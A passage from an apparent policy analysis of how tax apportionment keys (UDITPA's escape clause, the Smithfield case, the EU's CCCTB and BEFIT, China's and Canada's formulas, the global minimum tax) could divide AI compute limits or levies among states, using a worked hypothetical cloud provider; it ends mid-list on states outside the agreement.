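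An agreement could add a fallback rule that divides any unattributed chips among the states by the chips' location. In the example, A would receive another 87,000 chips, B 69,600 and C 17,400, bringing their totals to 177,000, 75,600 and 47,400. Every chip would count once, but B would still report far fewer than the 120,000 on its territory, so it would still gain by choosing the payroll key. To remove that advantage, the agreement would have to require every state to count at least the chips it hosts, which would amount to a territorial count.

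### Where the incentive reverses

The comparison with tax works best for host states such as B. Under either a tax or a compute limit, B has a reason to stop counting machines, because counting them discourages companies from building there. If machines count in full toward a compute limit, 10,000 new chips in B use up 10,000 of its allowance. If the formula counts only sales, they use up none unless B's share of sales rises or the company's total compute grows.

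But in tax, a host state usually loses revenue when it moves to sales alone. B's share of the cloud provider's profit falls from 15.7% under equal weights to 5% under sales alone, which costs it $6.4 million a year at a 6% rate. That may be why some production-intensive states waited so long to switch. Under a compute limit, B has no such reason to wait, since it wants a smaller total anyway, so a shift that took American states decades could happen much faster.

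A compute limit reverses the incentive for user states. C gains revenue from a sales-only tax formula, but under a compute limit the same formula would count 195,000 chips against it instead of 30,000, so C would want a formula based on machines. A would want sales to count because its share of sales is smaller than its share of any other factor. Competition has nearly led US states to a common formula, but it would not do so among these three.

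If states share the proceeds of a levy and all charge the same rate, the company pays the same amount wherever it puts its machines. A weight on machines then does not discourage it from building, but does reward the host state. With equal weights, B receives another $1 million from the $30 million fund for every 30,000 chips that move there from another state. B would want a higher weight on machines, and might offer subsidies or cheap electricity to attract more of them. If each state could set its own rate on the compute attributed to it, the company's bill would again depend on where it put its machines, and host states would have the same reason as before to cut the weight.

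An agreement therefore needs to fix the weights for all its members, whether it sets a limit or a levy. For a limit, a direct count of machines or users is still better than any mixture of factors. Members have more room to bargain over a levy, and equal weights are a reasonable starting point because they give each kind of state a share.

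## Testing a key against gaming, and allowing exceptions

Fixing the weights for every member stops governments from picking their own, but companies can still adapt to the agreed weights. Governments can work out in advance how much a company would gain by adapting if they take an example company, change one of its figures at a time, and calculate how many chips the key then attributes to a different state.

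### One change at a time

Suppose a fourth state, D, stays outside the agreement and has no limit on compute. The hypothetical cloud provider has no machines, staff or sales there at first. A chip that the key attributes to D counts towards nobody's limit, so the company has a reason to push D's share up. It considers four changes:

- It moves 30,000 chips, or 10% of its machines, from A to D.
- It counts 30% of its payroll, or $150 million a year, in D instead of A.
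- It books enough low-value sales in D to double its total receipts.
- It reserves as much grid capacity in D as it has built in the other three states together.

The table shows the share of the company's compute that D would receive after each change. The equal-weight key counts chips as property. The 90/10 key uses contracted grid capacity, as the German bill on data centres would. The company's contracts match what it has built in every row except the last.

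| Change | Territorial count | Equal weights | 90/10 capacity key | Sales alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines moved to D | 10% | 3.3% | 9% | 0% |
| Payroll counted in D | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Low-value sales booked in D | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Grid capacity reserved in D | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

The first two rows multiply the percentage points moved by the factor's weight. The last two work differently, because the company adds something in D without taking anything away elsewhere. If it adds *r* times its existing total, the result is:

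**D's share = weight × r ÷ (1 + r)**

If receipts double, *r* is 1 and D gets half the weight on sales. Under a formula that uses only sales, D receives 50% of the total, or 150,000 chips, even though it has no machines.

A low figure in the table can be a bad result. In the first row the chips have moved to D, so the right answer under a limit is 10%. Sales alone gives 0%, so the company could move its entire fleet to D without changing any state's total. Equal weights take only 10,000 chips off A's count, although 30,000 have left. In the other three rows no chips have moved, so the right answer is zero.

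Compared with a territorial count, the payroll and sales factors reduce the effect of a real move and make moves on paper possible. They have one advantage over a key with a single, easily inflated factor, which is that the extra sales shift only a third as many chips under equal weights as under sales alone.

Shifts from different factors add up. If the company made the first three changes together, equal weights would attribute 30% of its compute to D, or 90,000 chips, though only 30,000 were there. Repeating the same change has a smaller effect each time. Tripling the receipts instead of doubling them would raise D's share from 16.7% to 22.2%.

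The test also shows which change a company would choose. Suppose A has a limit of 150,000 chips, and equal weights attribute 160,000 to it. The company can comply by cutting A's share of any one factor by ten percentage points. It could ship 30,000 chips to D, worth $300 million at $10,000 each. It could instead count $50 million of wages in D, or inflate its total receipts by half, which would lower A's share of sales from 30% to 20%. The company is unlikely to ship the chips if it can make either of the other two changes on paper.

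### Cheap moves and visible ones

The next table ranks the moves by their probable cost to the company and by how hard they are to detect. It lists paying people in D only on paper separately from actually relocating them there, because both have the same effect on the key.

| Move | Cost (1 = cheapest) | Basis | Detection (1 = hardest) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book low-value sales | 1 | Evidence | 2 | Judgement |
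| Reassign wages on paper | 2 | Judgement | 1 | Some evidence |
| Reserve unused grid capacity | 3 | Judgement | 3 | Judgement |
| Relocate staff | 4 | Some evidence | 4 | Judgement |
| Relocate machines | 5 | Judgement | 5 | Some evidence |

The evidence on low-value sales comes from Microsoft's short-term securities. They earned a small profit, so padding its sales with them cost the company nothing, whether or not it bought them for that purpose. The auditors could see the receipts in the accounts, but had to compare profit margins to tell that anything was wrong.

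The evidence on wages comes from Germany, where audits are weak and recorded pay responded to tax differences but the number of jobs did not. This suggests moving people is harder than moving their recorded pay, although German labour law may explain part of the result.

Sastry and colleagues argue that large clusters are detectable, which supports ranking machines last. The cost ranking for machines is a guess, and it could be wrong for a company that is about to replace its chips anyway, since it would only need to have the new ones delivered to a different address. Nobody has tested any of these ranks on AI companies.

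If the ranking is roughly right, the two cheapest ways to game the key, which are also the hardest to catch, manipulate the sales and payroll factors. A key used to set limits should therefore leave both factors out. A key used for a levy may need them for fairness, but auditors should then spend most of their time checking sales and wages rather than counting machines.

### Section 18

A key that does well in such a test can still give an absurd result for a particular company. Section 18 of UDITPA, the 1957 model act, is an escape clause for cases where the standard rules do not "fairly represent the extent of the taxpayer's business activity" in the state. The company may then petition for a different method, or the tax agency may require one. The alternatives are separate accounting, dropping a factor, adding a factor, or any other method that divides the income equitably.

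Anyone who wants to depart from the formula has to meet the same standard of proof as California's officials did in Microsoft's case. More than twenty states have a version of the clause that allows such departures, according to Dobay (2026) in *GeTtin’ SALTy Episode 78*, a tax lawyers' podcast.

Tax agencies, not just companies, use this exception. California relied on it to take Microsoft's redemptions out of the sales factor. Hamilton (2026) reports in *Alternative Apportionment* that South Carolina's Court of Appeals let the state require combined reporting from Tractor Supply, a retailer, because separate accounts with internal prices did not fairly represent its business there. The state's legislature has also required the tax agency to notify companies and explain its reasons when it proposes a different method. In February 2026, a court sent another case of forced combined reporting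 back to the agency to apply the new law, according to Arvold and Myers (2026) in *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup*.

Apple's dispute with Nebraska arose because a 2017 change in federal tax law made the company report more than a decade of foreign earnings on one return. Apple and the state each proposed an adjustment to the sales factor. A district court rejected the state's approach and sent the case back for a new decision.

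Courts long treated the clause as a remedy for rare and unusual cases. Hamilton writes that the spread of sales-only formulas is now testing that standard, with Smithfield's case in California as the most closely watched example.

### Smithfield's hogs

Smithfield raises hogs, slaughters them and sells the meat. In 2014, the tax year in dispute, only one of its 30 processing plants was in California, according to KPMG's *California* (2026). That plant produced less than 0.5% of the company's total volume, and none of the hog farms were in the state, as Reed Smith's *California court* notes. California had 6.65% of the company's sales, 1.07% of its property and 0.72% of its payroll. A formula based only on sales therefore assigned the state 6.65% of the profit, while one that weighted all three factors equally would have assigned it 2.81%.

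California requires a three-factor formula for businesses that get more than half of their gross receipts from agriculture, and Smithfield argued that it was one of them. If the court disagreed, Smithfield wanted to use the same formula under the escape clause.

On the second point, Smithfield argued that it had little control over the market price of pork and made its profit by breeding, feeding and processing hogs more cheaply than its competitors. Almost all of that work was done outside California. A formula that ignored the work treated the world's largest hog producer as if it only sold meat.

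The California Franchise Tax Board's *Staff's Brief* answered that 61% of voters had chosen to measure business activity by sales, so "business activity" in the escape clause meant the company's market in California. It argued that Smithfield had not shown that the sales factor measured that market wrongly. It also argued that Microsoft's case was different because Microsoft mixed two kinds of receipts with very different margins, whereas Smithfield had a single business. The brief added that the hog farms lost money in 2016 and 2017, while packaged meats earned most of the profit. But those figures come from separate accounts that use internal prices for the hogs, so they are weak evidence of where the profit arose.

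Each side measured the gap in the way that suited it. Smithfield said that a three-factor formula would cut California's share by 58% in 2014, more than the cut of about half in Microsoft's case. The agency said that the average gap over four years was only 4.15 percentage points, compared with 63 in *Hans Rees*, the 1931 case from North Carolina. Smithfield's measure is more useful, since a company whose share doubles pays twice the tax whether the share rises from 3% to 6% or from 30% to 60%. But neither measure can show which formula is right, because each gives only the distance between the two.

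Judge Gary Roberts ruled for Smithfield on both arguments in February 2026. The agriculture ruling depended on whether the law classifies a company's business by its activities or its products. The agency's regulation used products and excluded processed meat. Smithfield's farms sold $3.4 billion of hogs in 2014, but $2.9 billion of that was to the company's own plants, so under the agency's test at most about 3.5% of its outside sales were agricultural. The court used activities and put the figure at 61%, according to Grant Thornton's *California corporation franchise tax decision favors taxpayer*. It held the regulation invalid because the statute refers only to activities.

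The court then held that Smithfield would have won under the escape clause anyway. It found that 1.02% of the company's income-producing activity took place in California, while the sales factor assigned 6.65% there. The court's remedy, the three-factor formula, reduced California's share only to 2.81%, because sales still count for a third. KPMG incorrectly gives the formula's result as 1%.

The agency's best argument was that relief for Smithfield could bring back the formula that the voters had replaced, because any manufacturer that sells to Californians from a factory elsewhere could make much the same case. According to Reed Smith, the court replied that the clause also covers the state's rules on property and payroll, and that nobody could use it to correct those rules if sales were the only measure of distortion. This is a fair reading of the text, but relief could still bring back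 the old formula. The agency accepted that the clause could still correct a distorted sales factor, as it had for Microsoft, so the agency's reading didn't make the clause useless.

The judge rejected the tax agency's 38 objections in April, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Smithfield Cements Win on California Income Tax Treatment* (2026). The final decision is dated April 28. Pillsbury's *California Trial Court Finalizes Ruling for Taxpayer in Smithfield Apportionment Dispute* called an appeal uncertain, while Grant Thornton thought one likely. Nobody seems to have reported one so far. Other California courts do not have to follow a trial court's decision, so the case will carry much more weight if a higher court upholds it.

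### Keys for whole industries

A legislature can also write a different formula for an entire industry, so that each company doesn't have to prove the usual one is unfair. California, for example, has a three-factor rule for agriculture and extraction. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Apportionment and allocation* records that banks and other financial businesses lost the same treatment from 2025. According to Grant Thornton, the court understood the farming rule as meant to spare businesses that have little choice about where they operate. CCH's *State Tax SmartCharts* lists Mississippi in 2023 as having no general formula, only designated ones for particular lines of business and a sales formula for everyone else.

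Transport companies need special formulas because their equipment moves. If officials counted an airline's aircraft on 31 December, the result would depend on where each one happened to be parked. The Multistate Tax Commission's model rule for airlines divides the value of aircraft among states in proportion to departures, with more weight for more valuable types of aircraft. Its rule for railroads uses the miles that locomotives and cars travel in each state. For pipelines, some states count barrel-miles (one barrel of oil carried one mile).

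These measures are useful because they count work done in a place and because companies already record departures and miles to run their business. But they do not settle every dispute. Arvold and Myers report that Ohio's Board of Tax Appeals decided the railroad CSX's transport receipts belong where the customer gets the benefit, not where the railroad performs the service.

A cloud provider resembles a pipeline company more than an airline. Its machines stay in one place while other people's work passes through them, and it can send a job to a data centre in another state within seconds. The closest equivalent to a barrel-mile would be an hour of work on a chip, weighted by the chip's performance. Suppose the provider has identical chips in states A, B and C, and they are busy 50%, 90% and 70% of the time, respectively.

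| | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 150,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Average number in use | 75,000 | 108,000 | 21,000 |
| Share of chips | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of work done | 36.8% | 52.9% | 10.3% |

B moves from second place to first because its machines are busier. Use would be a reasonable basis for the machine factor in a levy, since B's grid powered more than half of the work. A limit still has to count idle chips, so the transport formulas are little help in setting one. They are also harder to game in transport than they would be for compute. An airline that wanted more departures from one state would have to pay for the fuel and crew to fly them, whereas a cloud provider could run pointless jobs for little more than the price of electricity.

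An industry key also needs a definition of the industry, and Smithfield's case shows how much two definitions can differ. A law that defined AI companies by what they sell might miss a social network that uses 100,000 chips to choose which advertisements it shows, but a threshold based on the number of chips would include it.

### What exceptions cost

The refund Smithfield won for 2014 is worth about $940,000 by the company's calculations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Smithfield Scores Preferred California Income Tax Treatment* (2026). The company claimed it in 2018 and, after the agency's board denied its petition, sued in October 2021, as Reed Smith's *Alternative apportionment* (2022) reports. It got a final trial decision in April 2026, more than eleven years after the tax year ended. A tax authority can pay a refund late, with interest, but correcting a limit on compute that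 late would not work, because most of the chips in dispute would be obsolete before the court ruled.

One successful claim also encourages others. Grant Thornton advised companies in businesses close to agriculture to consider filing for refunds in case the ruling stands, and saw an opportunity for companies in any industry with a small presence in California and a large share of sales there. CohnReznick's *Potential California income tax savings with three-factor apportionment* offers planning and refund strategies after the decision. Reed Smith says similar cases are pending in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. These firms earn fees from such claims, so they may overstate the prospects, but their advice suggests how companies will respond.

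Hamilton reports that Gandhi, the tax lawyer who traced the history of the property factor, told a conference in 2026 that the sales-only formula these companies are attacking "had its origins in tax avoidance and tax minimization" and has no special claim to be fair. If that is right, the remedy is to change the formula for everyone. An escape clause is for a company that is unlike the rest. When hundreds of companies could make the same complaint, the weights are wrong, and deciding the cases one by one only favours those that can afford lawyers.

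Legislatures can avoid lawsuits by defining the exception numerically, but a company can then adjust its figures to cross the threshold. CCH lists a Kansas rule that lets a company drop payroll from the formula if its payroll factor is more than twice the average of its property and sales factors. In the running example, A has 80% of the payroll, 50% of the machines and 30% of the sales. The average of the last two is 40%, so payroll is exactly twice the average and the company just fails to qualify. If it moved one more percentage point of payroll, or $5 million, to A, it could drop the factor. A's total would then fall by a quarter, from 160,000 chips to 120,000, even though the company had increased its payroll there.

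An exception in one state can also stop the states' counts from adding up to the company's total. Suppose all three states count only sales, which gives C 195,000 chips. The company persuades C, as Smithfield persuaded the court in California, that three equally weighted factors would be fairer. C's count drops to 93,000, but A and B still count only sales, so no state counts the other 102,000 chips. If the exception applied in all three states, A's count would rise from 90,000 to 160,000 and B's from 15,000 to 47,000, and every chip would still be counted once.

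Another advantage of a common decision is that somebody would argue against the company. Under a limit, the company will complain about C's high count, and C will gladly agree. Neither will complain that B counts 15,000 chips when 120,000 are on its territory. If any exception for C automatically raised the totals of A and B, those governments would have a reason to examine the claim. The agreement should also let any member ask for an exception when it thinks a count is too low, as tax agencies can under section 18.

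A limit based on a territorial count hardly needs exceptions, because officials who miscount the machines can count them again. A levy divided by several factors probably does need a narrow escape clause, with a deadline of months and the standard key in force until the decision. Before granting a request, members should test the proposed replacement in the same way as the original key. If equal weights replaced sales alone, as the Californian court ordered, the gain from doubling receipts would fall from 50 percentage points to 16.7. But the company could then shift ten points by reassigning 30% of its wages, which would have gained it nothing under sales alone.

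## Getting governments to adopt one key

An agreement can fix the weights and restrict exceptions only if governments sign it. American states drifted away from the formula they once shared, and German towns use the keys that federal law prescribes. The European Union is a closer parallel to a compute agreement because its members are sovereign states and any one of them can block a common formula.

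### The proposals of 2011 and 2016

In 2011 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the common consolidated corporate tax base (CCCTB). A company's EU affiliates would add up their profits and losses, and the member states would divide the total by sales, assets and labour, with a third of the weight on each. Labour was half payroll and half number of employees, so the formula was:

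**share = ⅓ sales + ⅓ assets + ⅙ payroll + ⅙ employees**

Each term is a state's share of the company's EU total. The proposal counted a sale of goods in the state where delivery to the customer ended, and a service in the state where the supplier physically carried it out. Its definition of employees included people who did similar work without a direct contract, which would have captured some of the outsourced work that other payroll factors miss.

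The proposal counted land, buildings and equipment as assets, but not patents or brands. It valued rented equipment at eight times the annual rent, the American multiple that works badly for chips. Delpeuch and colleagues give the usual reasons for leaving patents and brands out of a formula: valuing them would bring back the pricing disputes that the formula is meant to avoid, and researchers' wages and laboratories already reflect part of their value.

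How the key defines the location of a sale can matter as much to a state as the weights do. If sales count where the customers are, this key gives the hypothetical cloud provider's home state A 51.1% of the total, host state B 15.9% and user state C 33.0%. But a tax office could argue that a provider carries out its service at the data centre. If sales counted there instead, B would receive 27.6% and C only 14.7%.

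A tax law of this kind needs the consent of every national government in the Council of the EU. The European Parliament gives only an opinion. This is a severe test for any formula that redivides profit the states already tax, because the changes in their shares cancel out:

**sum of (new share − old share) over all states = 0**

If one state's share rises, another's must fall, and the losing state's government has a veto. It may still agree if it gets something else, such as simpler administration, revenue recovered from tax avoidance or a direct payment. The Commission could promise the first two only in general terms. Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had good reason to doubt that these benefits would make up for a smaller share.

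The Commission tried again in 2016. It proposed making the system compulsory for groups with revenue above €750 million, and it split the plan into two laws so that governments could agree on how to calculate profit before deciding how to divide it, but they agreed on neither. According to the Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2025), the Council also put the proposals on hold because of the global tax talks that started in parallel. The Commission withdrew them after it proposed a replacement in 2023.

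The European Parliament's *Common consolidated corporate tax base (CCCTB)* summarises amendments in which Parliament suggested two ways round a veto. If the Council failed to agree, Parliament wanted the Commission to start again under the ordinary procedure, which does not require unanimity. As a last resort, a group of willing states would go ahead alone. Neither happened. The second route would have left out the states with the most to lose from the formula, which are often those where companies book the profit.

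### BEFIT puts off the formula

The replacement, Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation (BEFIT), avoids the argument over factors at first. From July 2028 until June 2035 at the latest, each company in a group would receive a share of the combined profit equal to its share of the group's taxable results over the previous three years. If three companies had average taxable results of €60 million, €30 million and €10 million, and the group then earned €120 million, they would receive €72 million, €36 million and €12 million. Each state would tax the amount assigned to its own companies.

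Basing shares on past results keeps the change in each state's share close to zero on the first day, which makes the rule politically attractive. But those results come from separate accounting, so they depend on the prices the group used for its internal deals. A group that had shifted profit to a low-tax affiliate before 2028 would keep the benefit, and it could raise that affiliate's future share by shifting more. The Commission therefore proposed to treat an affiliate as high-risk if its income or expenses from deals within the group rose to at least 10% above their three-year average.

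During the transition, the Commission would study possible factors and could then propose a formula. But the European Parliament's *Business in Europe* (2025), which compares the Commission's text with Parliament's amendments, shows that the transitional rule would continue until an amendment replaced it, which would again require unanimity. A state that benefited from the past shares could keep them indefinitely by voting no, so the 2035 deadline is much weaker than it looks.

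In November 2025, Parliament voted for a version that would end the transition in 2033 and require the Commission to propose a permanent formula before then, based on sales, labour, assets and digital presence. The vote was 370 to 160, with 107 abstentions, according to Damiani's *European Parliament adopts its position on framework for taxation of corporate income*. Parliament's version would still keep the past shares in force until governments adopted the new formula.

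The European Commission replied in January 2026 with its *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution*. It did not give a detailed position while the Council was discussing the proposal, but said that a formula based on factors could be "a promising way forward". It still preferred to start with the transition and study the factors in the meantime.

The Council has discussed BEFIT little. Its December 2025 report said that the Danish presidency had decided to concentrate on other priorities, and PwC (2026) noted that the programme of the next presidency, Cyprus's, omitted BEFIT. The legislative section of the Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026), approved in June, does not mention it either. Ireland, which took over the presidency for the second half of 2026, aimed to conclude a law on sharing tax data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EU Aims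 to Finalize Tax Data-Sharing Bill by End of the Year* (2026). In early December 2026 the Council still appeared to have no agreed position on BEFIT.

The Commission is still pursuing BEFIT, though it has dropped other tax plans. The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports that Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra defended withdrawing several of them by saying they had no realistic prospect of unanimity. One was a directive on the internal prices that BEFIT's past shares depend on.

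The parliaments of Ireland, Malta and Sweden have formally objected to BEFIT, arguing that it goes beyond what the EU should decide. Ireland has also opposed related proposals. In September 2026 the French finance minister called for the tax paid by technology multinationals to be distributed more fairly across the EU, according to The Irish Times' *French minister wants Ireland to share its technology tax billions* (2026). The Irish finance minister, Simon Harris, replied that Ireland has absolute competence over its taxes and the EU cannot change that, according to The Irish Times' *Tax take from Irish-based tech companies will not be shared* (2026). Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reports that by 2 December Ireland was also promising to oppose an EU digital tax. Neither dispute is about BEFIT, but a government with this position is unlikely to vote for a formula that counts users.

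### A fourth factor for data, or for compute

The digital presence factor has a predecessor in the CCCTB formula, to which the European Parliament voted in March 2018, by 438 to 145, to add a fourth factor: the volume of personal data that a company collected and exploited for commercial purposes. According to Parliament's *MEPs approve new EU corporate tax plan which embraces “digital presence”*, companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Google treat personal data as a highly valuable asset, but tax authorities do not consider it when calculating tax.

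The volume of data is a poor measure of its value, since an hour of video takes up far more storage than a list of names and bank balances that may be worth more. Parliament also wanted companies to measure the data at the end of the tax year. A company could delete or move records just before that date, much as it could move chips out of a state before a count.

By 2025 Parliament had replaced personal data with digital presence, but it did not say how to measure a state's share. The Commission took the term to mean *significant economic presence*, which Parliament defined elsewhere in its amendments. A group has such a presence in a state if its revenue there exceeds €1 million. This test can determine whether the state may tax the group, but not how much of the profit the state should receive, since revenue of €2 million passes it just as €200 million does. If governments used the revenue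 itself as the factor, they would be counting sales twice.

Governments might instead add a compute factor to a formula for profit. Suppose the hypothetical provider earns $1 billion, and its three states add compute as a fourth factor and weight all four equally. Its users are distributed among the states in the same proportions as its sales, and its compute in the same proportions as its machines.

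| Profit assigned ($ million) | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines, payroll and sales only | 533.3 | 156.7 | 310.0 |
| With users as a fourth factor | 475.0 | 130.0 | 395.0 |
| With compute as a fourth factor | 525.0 | 217.5 | 257.5 |

Either addition would make the formula look more modern, but counting users moves profit to C, while counting compute moves it to B. In this example, the compute factor duplicates the machine factor, so governments could get the same result by doubling the weight on machines. A separate compute factor would matter for a company whose chips are a small share of its assets, or whose book values misstate how much its chips can do.

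Compute would be easier to define than digital presence, and officials could check it against chipmakers' sales records, but governments could still veto its use. The European record is weak evidence that they would accept any new factor, because only the European Parliament has voted for one, and it cannot enact it. The record is better evidence that legislators should settle how to measure a factor before voting for it. Parliament twice chose a fourth factor before anyone had done so, so the states that stood to lose did not have to answer a precise proposal.

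### Who gains from which key

Delpeuch and colleagues estimate that formulary apportionment would move around 30% of the world's taxing rights over large multinationals' profits between countries. The biggest winners would each gain close to 4% of the world total, and the biggest losers would lose a similar amount.

The estimate makes the unusual assumption that each country uses whichever of two formulas gives it a larger share of profits. One formula weights sales, employment and capital equally, and the other counts only sales. The researchers compared each country's share under the formula that favors it with its present share of reported profits, averaged over 2018 and 2019, and added up the gains.

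Since the countries use different formulas, their shares add up to more than 100%, and some of the 30% is double counting. No country would gain more if all of them had to use the same one of the two formulas, so neither formula could move more than 30%. For the provider's chips, equal weights move 24.3% to another state's total compared with a territorial count, and sales alone moves 55%. If each state picks the formula that gives it more, the gains add up to 58.3%, which is more than either formula would move on its own.

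According to the same note, countries with large consumer markets or lasting trade deficits tend to prefer a sales factor, and exporting countries payroll or assets. High-tax countries have another reason to prefer sales, since customers rarely move to avoid a company's tax. Resource exporters argue for a factor tied to the place of extraction. A country with cheap electricity and many data centres would probably make a similar argument about compute, but companies can build data centres elsewhere.

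*An Assessment of Global Formula Apportionment* (De Mooij, Liu and Prihardini, 2021) estimates that the global tax base shrinks by about 10% when groups combine profits and losses. A smaller base makes it harder for the winners to compensate the losers. Suppose A, B and C divide a base of $100 million in the ratio 50:40:10. They then adopt the equal-weight key, and the base falls to $90 million. A receives $48.0 million, B $14.1 million and C $27.9 million. C gains $17.9 million, but A and B lose $27.9 million between them, and A loses even though its percentage share has risen.

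Delpeuch and colleagues expect the effect on worldwide tax revenue to be roughly neutral, because a formula would also move profit from tax havens to countries with higher rates. That helps the countries that recover the profit, but not necessarily those that lose from the formula. A compute base doesn't shrink this way, so total gains equal total losses, and under a levy the winners could afford to compensate the losers in full.

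### China, Canada and the minimum tax

Governments have adopted uniform keys elsewhere. In each case they found some way round the problem that a loser can say no.

**China.** A national law that took effect in 2008 required companies to file one return covering the head office and all branches. Jones Day's *Chinese Local Governments Fight For Their Share Of Tax Revenue* (2008) explains that if all the tax had gone to the head office's city, many inland provinces would have lost revenue to the richer coast. The finance ministry, the tax administration and the central bank therefore issued a formula. It assigns half of the tax to the head office and divides the rest among the branches by revenue (weighted 35%), payroll (35%) and assets (30%).

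The State Administration of Taxation (2012) issued rules for 2013 onwards that keep this structure but divide the head office's half in two. A quarter of the total goes to the head office's locality and a quarter to the central treasury, from which the finance ministry makes transfers to local governments. The central government also keeps 60% of the tax that companies pay locally.

China has a single key mainly because the provinces had no veto, but the design also reduced their resistance. Beijing can use the central fund to compensate a province without reopening the formula. The rules exclude the largest state banks, the oil companies and the railways, whose tax goes to the central government anyway. Companies have little at stake because the tax rate is broadly the same everywhere. Jones Day notes that counting more branches in the formula generally should not change a company's total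 tax.

The result is not especially accurate. Jones Day calls the equal split between head office and branches arbitrary, and notes that a small branch in another province would receive half of the provisional tax even if nearly all the work took place at the head office.

Canada's provinces set their own corporate tax rates but use the same formula to divide a company's income among the places where it has a permanent establishment. Half is divided by gross revenue and half by wages. The federal government took over the provinces' income taxes during the Second World War. When the provinces began to levy their own again in 1962, it offered to collect the tax for any province that accepted the federal definition of income and the common formula. Most provinces now use this service. Quebec and Alberta collect their own corporate tax but follow essentially the same formula.

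A province that wanted a better formula for itself would have to give up cheap tax collection and set up its own tax office. This pressure is weaker than Beijing's, but it has worked for decades. Canada also avoided one difficult question by applying the formula to each company separately instead of to the whole group, so the prices that affiliates charge each other still matter.

**The global minimum tax.** In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax in each country where they operate. If a group pays less somewhere, that country or the parent's country can collect the difference. A backstop, the undertaxed profits rule, covers what neither of them collects. The other countries in the system then share the remainder:

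**share = ½ × share of employees + ½ × share of tangible assets**

Both figures were already in the country-by-country reports that large groups file. More important, no country had an existing share of this money, so a low weight on employees could disappoint a government but not take away revenue it was already collecting. The sums were also likely to be small, since the backstop applies only when every country with a prior right to tax has declined to do so. EU members adopted the minimum tax in December 2022 under the same unanimity rule that had stopped the CCCTB, although Hungary held out for months. Unanimous agreement on a key is therefore possible, but it is much harder to reach when the key redivides money that governments already have.

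The next table applies the keys to the hypothetical provider. It uses machines for assets and assumes that revenue counts where the customers are.

| Key | Home state A | Host state B | User state C | Central fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCCTB | 51.1% | 15.9% | 33.0% | – |
| China | 25.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Canada | 55.0% | 3.5% | 41.5% | – |
| Minimum tax backstop | 58.3% | 21.7% | 20.0% | – |

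B receives the least under the Canadian key, which ignores machines, and the most under the backstop. C receives twice as much under the Canadian key as under the backstop. All four keys have some rationale and governments have adopted three of them, so adoption is little help in deciding which one is right for compute.

Experience with corporate tax suggests that states would agree more easily on a levy on AI compute than on a limit. A new levy would resemble the minimum tax, since no state would yet have a share of the proceeds to defend. A limit would take away compute that states already have or plan to build. No government above the states can impose a limit, and nobody has offered them a service as useful as Canada's collection of provincial taxes.

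### Starting from present shares

Governments negotiating a limit might copy BEFIT and start from the present distribution of chips. Suppose A, B and C agree to cap the provider's fleet at its current 300,000 chips and give each state an allowance equal to the number it hosts. A receives 150,000, B 120,000 and C 30,000. No state has to remove any chips, so all three can sign.

Dividing allowances by present shares would leave C with 10% of the chips, despite its 65% of the customers, because it started late. C could never build more unless another state gave something up. Worldwide, the United States would receive about 54% of the allowances, based on Synergy's estimate of data centre capacity, and countries without AI data centres would receive none. Those countries would have good reason to refuse, so using present shares eases agreement more among the early builders than among all states.

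The choice of year also matters. If allowances depended on the chips in place at the end of next year, every government would have a reason to subsidise construction until then. A past date would prevent this. It would arbitrarily favour whoever built before anyone knew about the agreement, but governments couldn't manipulate it.

For a levy, governments could use a moving average, as BEFIT does. If C's share of the machines jumps from 10% to 55% because the company opens a large data centre there, a three-year average of past shares would give C 10% of the proceeds in the first year, then 25%, 40% and finally 55%. If the levy raised $30 million a year, C would receive $22.5 million over the first three years instead of $49.5 million. A moving average is fairer to newcomers than a fixed one, though three years is a large part of a chip's useful life.

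Another way is to fix the destination at the start and move towards it in steps. If *n* is the length of the transition in years, a state's share in year *t* is:

**share = (1 − t ÷ n) × present share + (t ÷ n) × final share**

Suppose the three states agree to use the equal-weight key to set allowances and phase them in over five years. B's allowance falls from 120,000 chips to 47,000, or by 14,600 a year, and C's rises from 30,000 to 93,000, or by 12,600 a year. If chips last about five years, B can comply mostly by not replacing old ones. An immediate change would force it to switch off 73,000 working chips. The formula sets the allowances, but officials would still count each state's chips by location, because a territorial count is the better measure for a limit.

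The original agreement must set the final shares. If the members leave them for a later vote, as BEFIT does, B can collect five years of favourable allowances and then veto the change. Agreeing at the start is harder, since B knows what it will lose, but the other states can still offer it something in return.

States that gain from a common key might compensate those that lose. Parliament's 2018 amendments included a fund, initially for seven years, through which states that gained revenue under the CCCTB would compensate those that lost it. In the example of the $30 million levy, moving from a territorial count to equal weights costs B $7.3 million a year, while C gains $6.3 million and A gains $1.0 million. If A and C covered B's whole loss in the first year, then reduced the payment each year by a seventh of the original amount, B would receive about $29 million over seven years. That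 may be enough to win B's consent, particularly if its government cares more about the next few budgets than about the distant future.

### States outside the agreement

Some states will not join. Delpeuch and colleagues discuss this problem for the apportionment of profit and note that the United States has stayed out of the United Nations negotiations on international tax, where formulary apportionment has come up again. American companies account for about 29% of the world's 2,000 largest firms and 34% of those firms' profits. The American share of AI compute is larger, at around three-quarters if it includes data centres that American companies run abroad. A compute agreement without the United States would therefore leave out most of the compute it was meant to divide.

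The note sets out three ways for participants to deal with outsiders. They can apply the formula anyway and accept that some profit will be taxed twice. They can renegotiate their tax treaties, perhaps all at once through a multilateral instrument. Or they can give companies relief for tax they pay to outsiders.

Suppose A and B charge a levy of $100 a chip and use the equal-weight key, while C stays out. A and B charge for 207,000 chips. What happens to the rest depends on C:

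- If C charges the same levy on the 30,000 chips within its borders, nobody charges for 63,000 chips.
- If C instead uses sales alone, it charges for 195,000 chips. The company pays for 402,000, or 102,000 more than it has.

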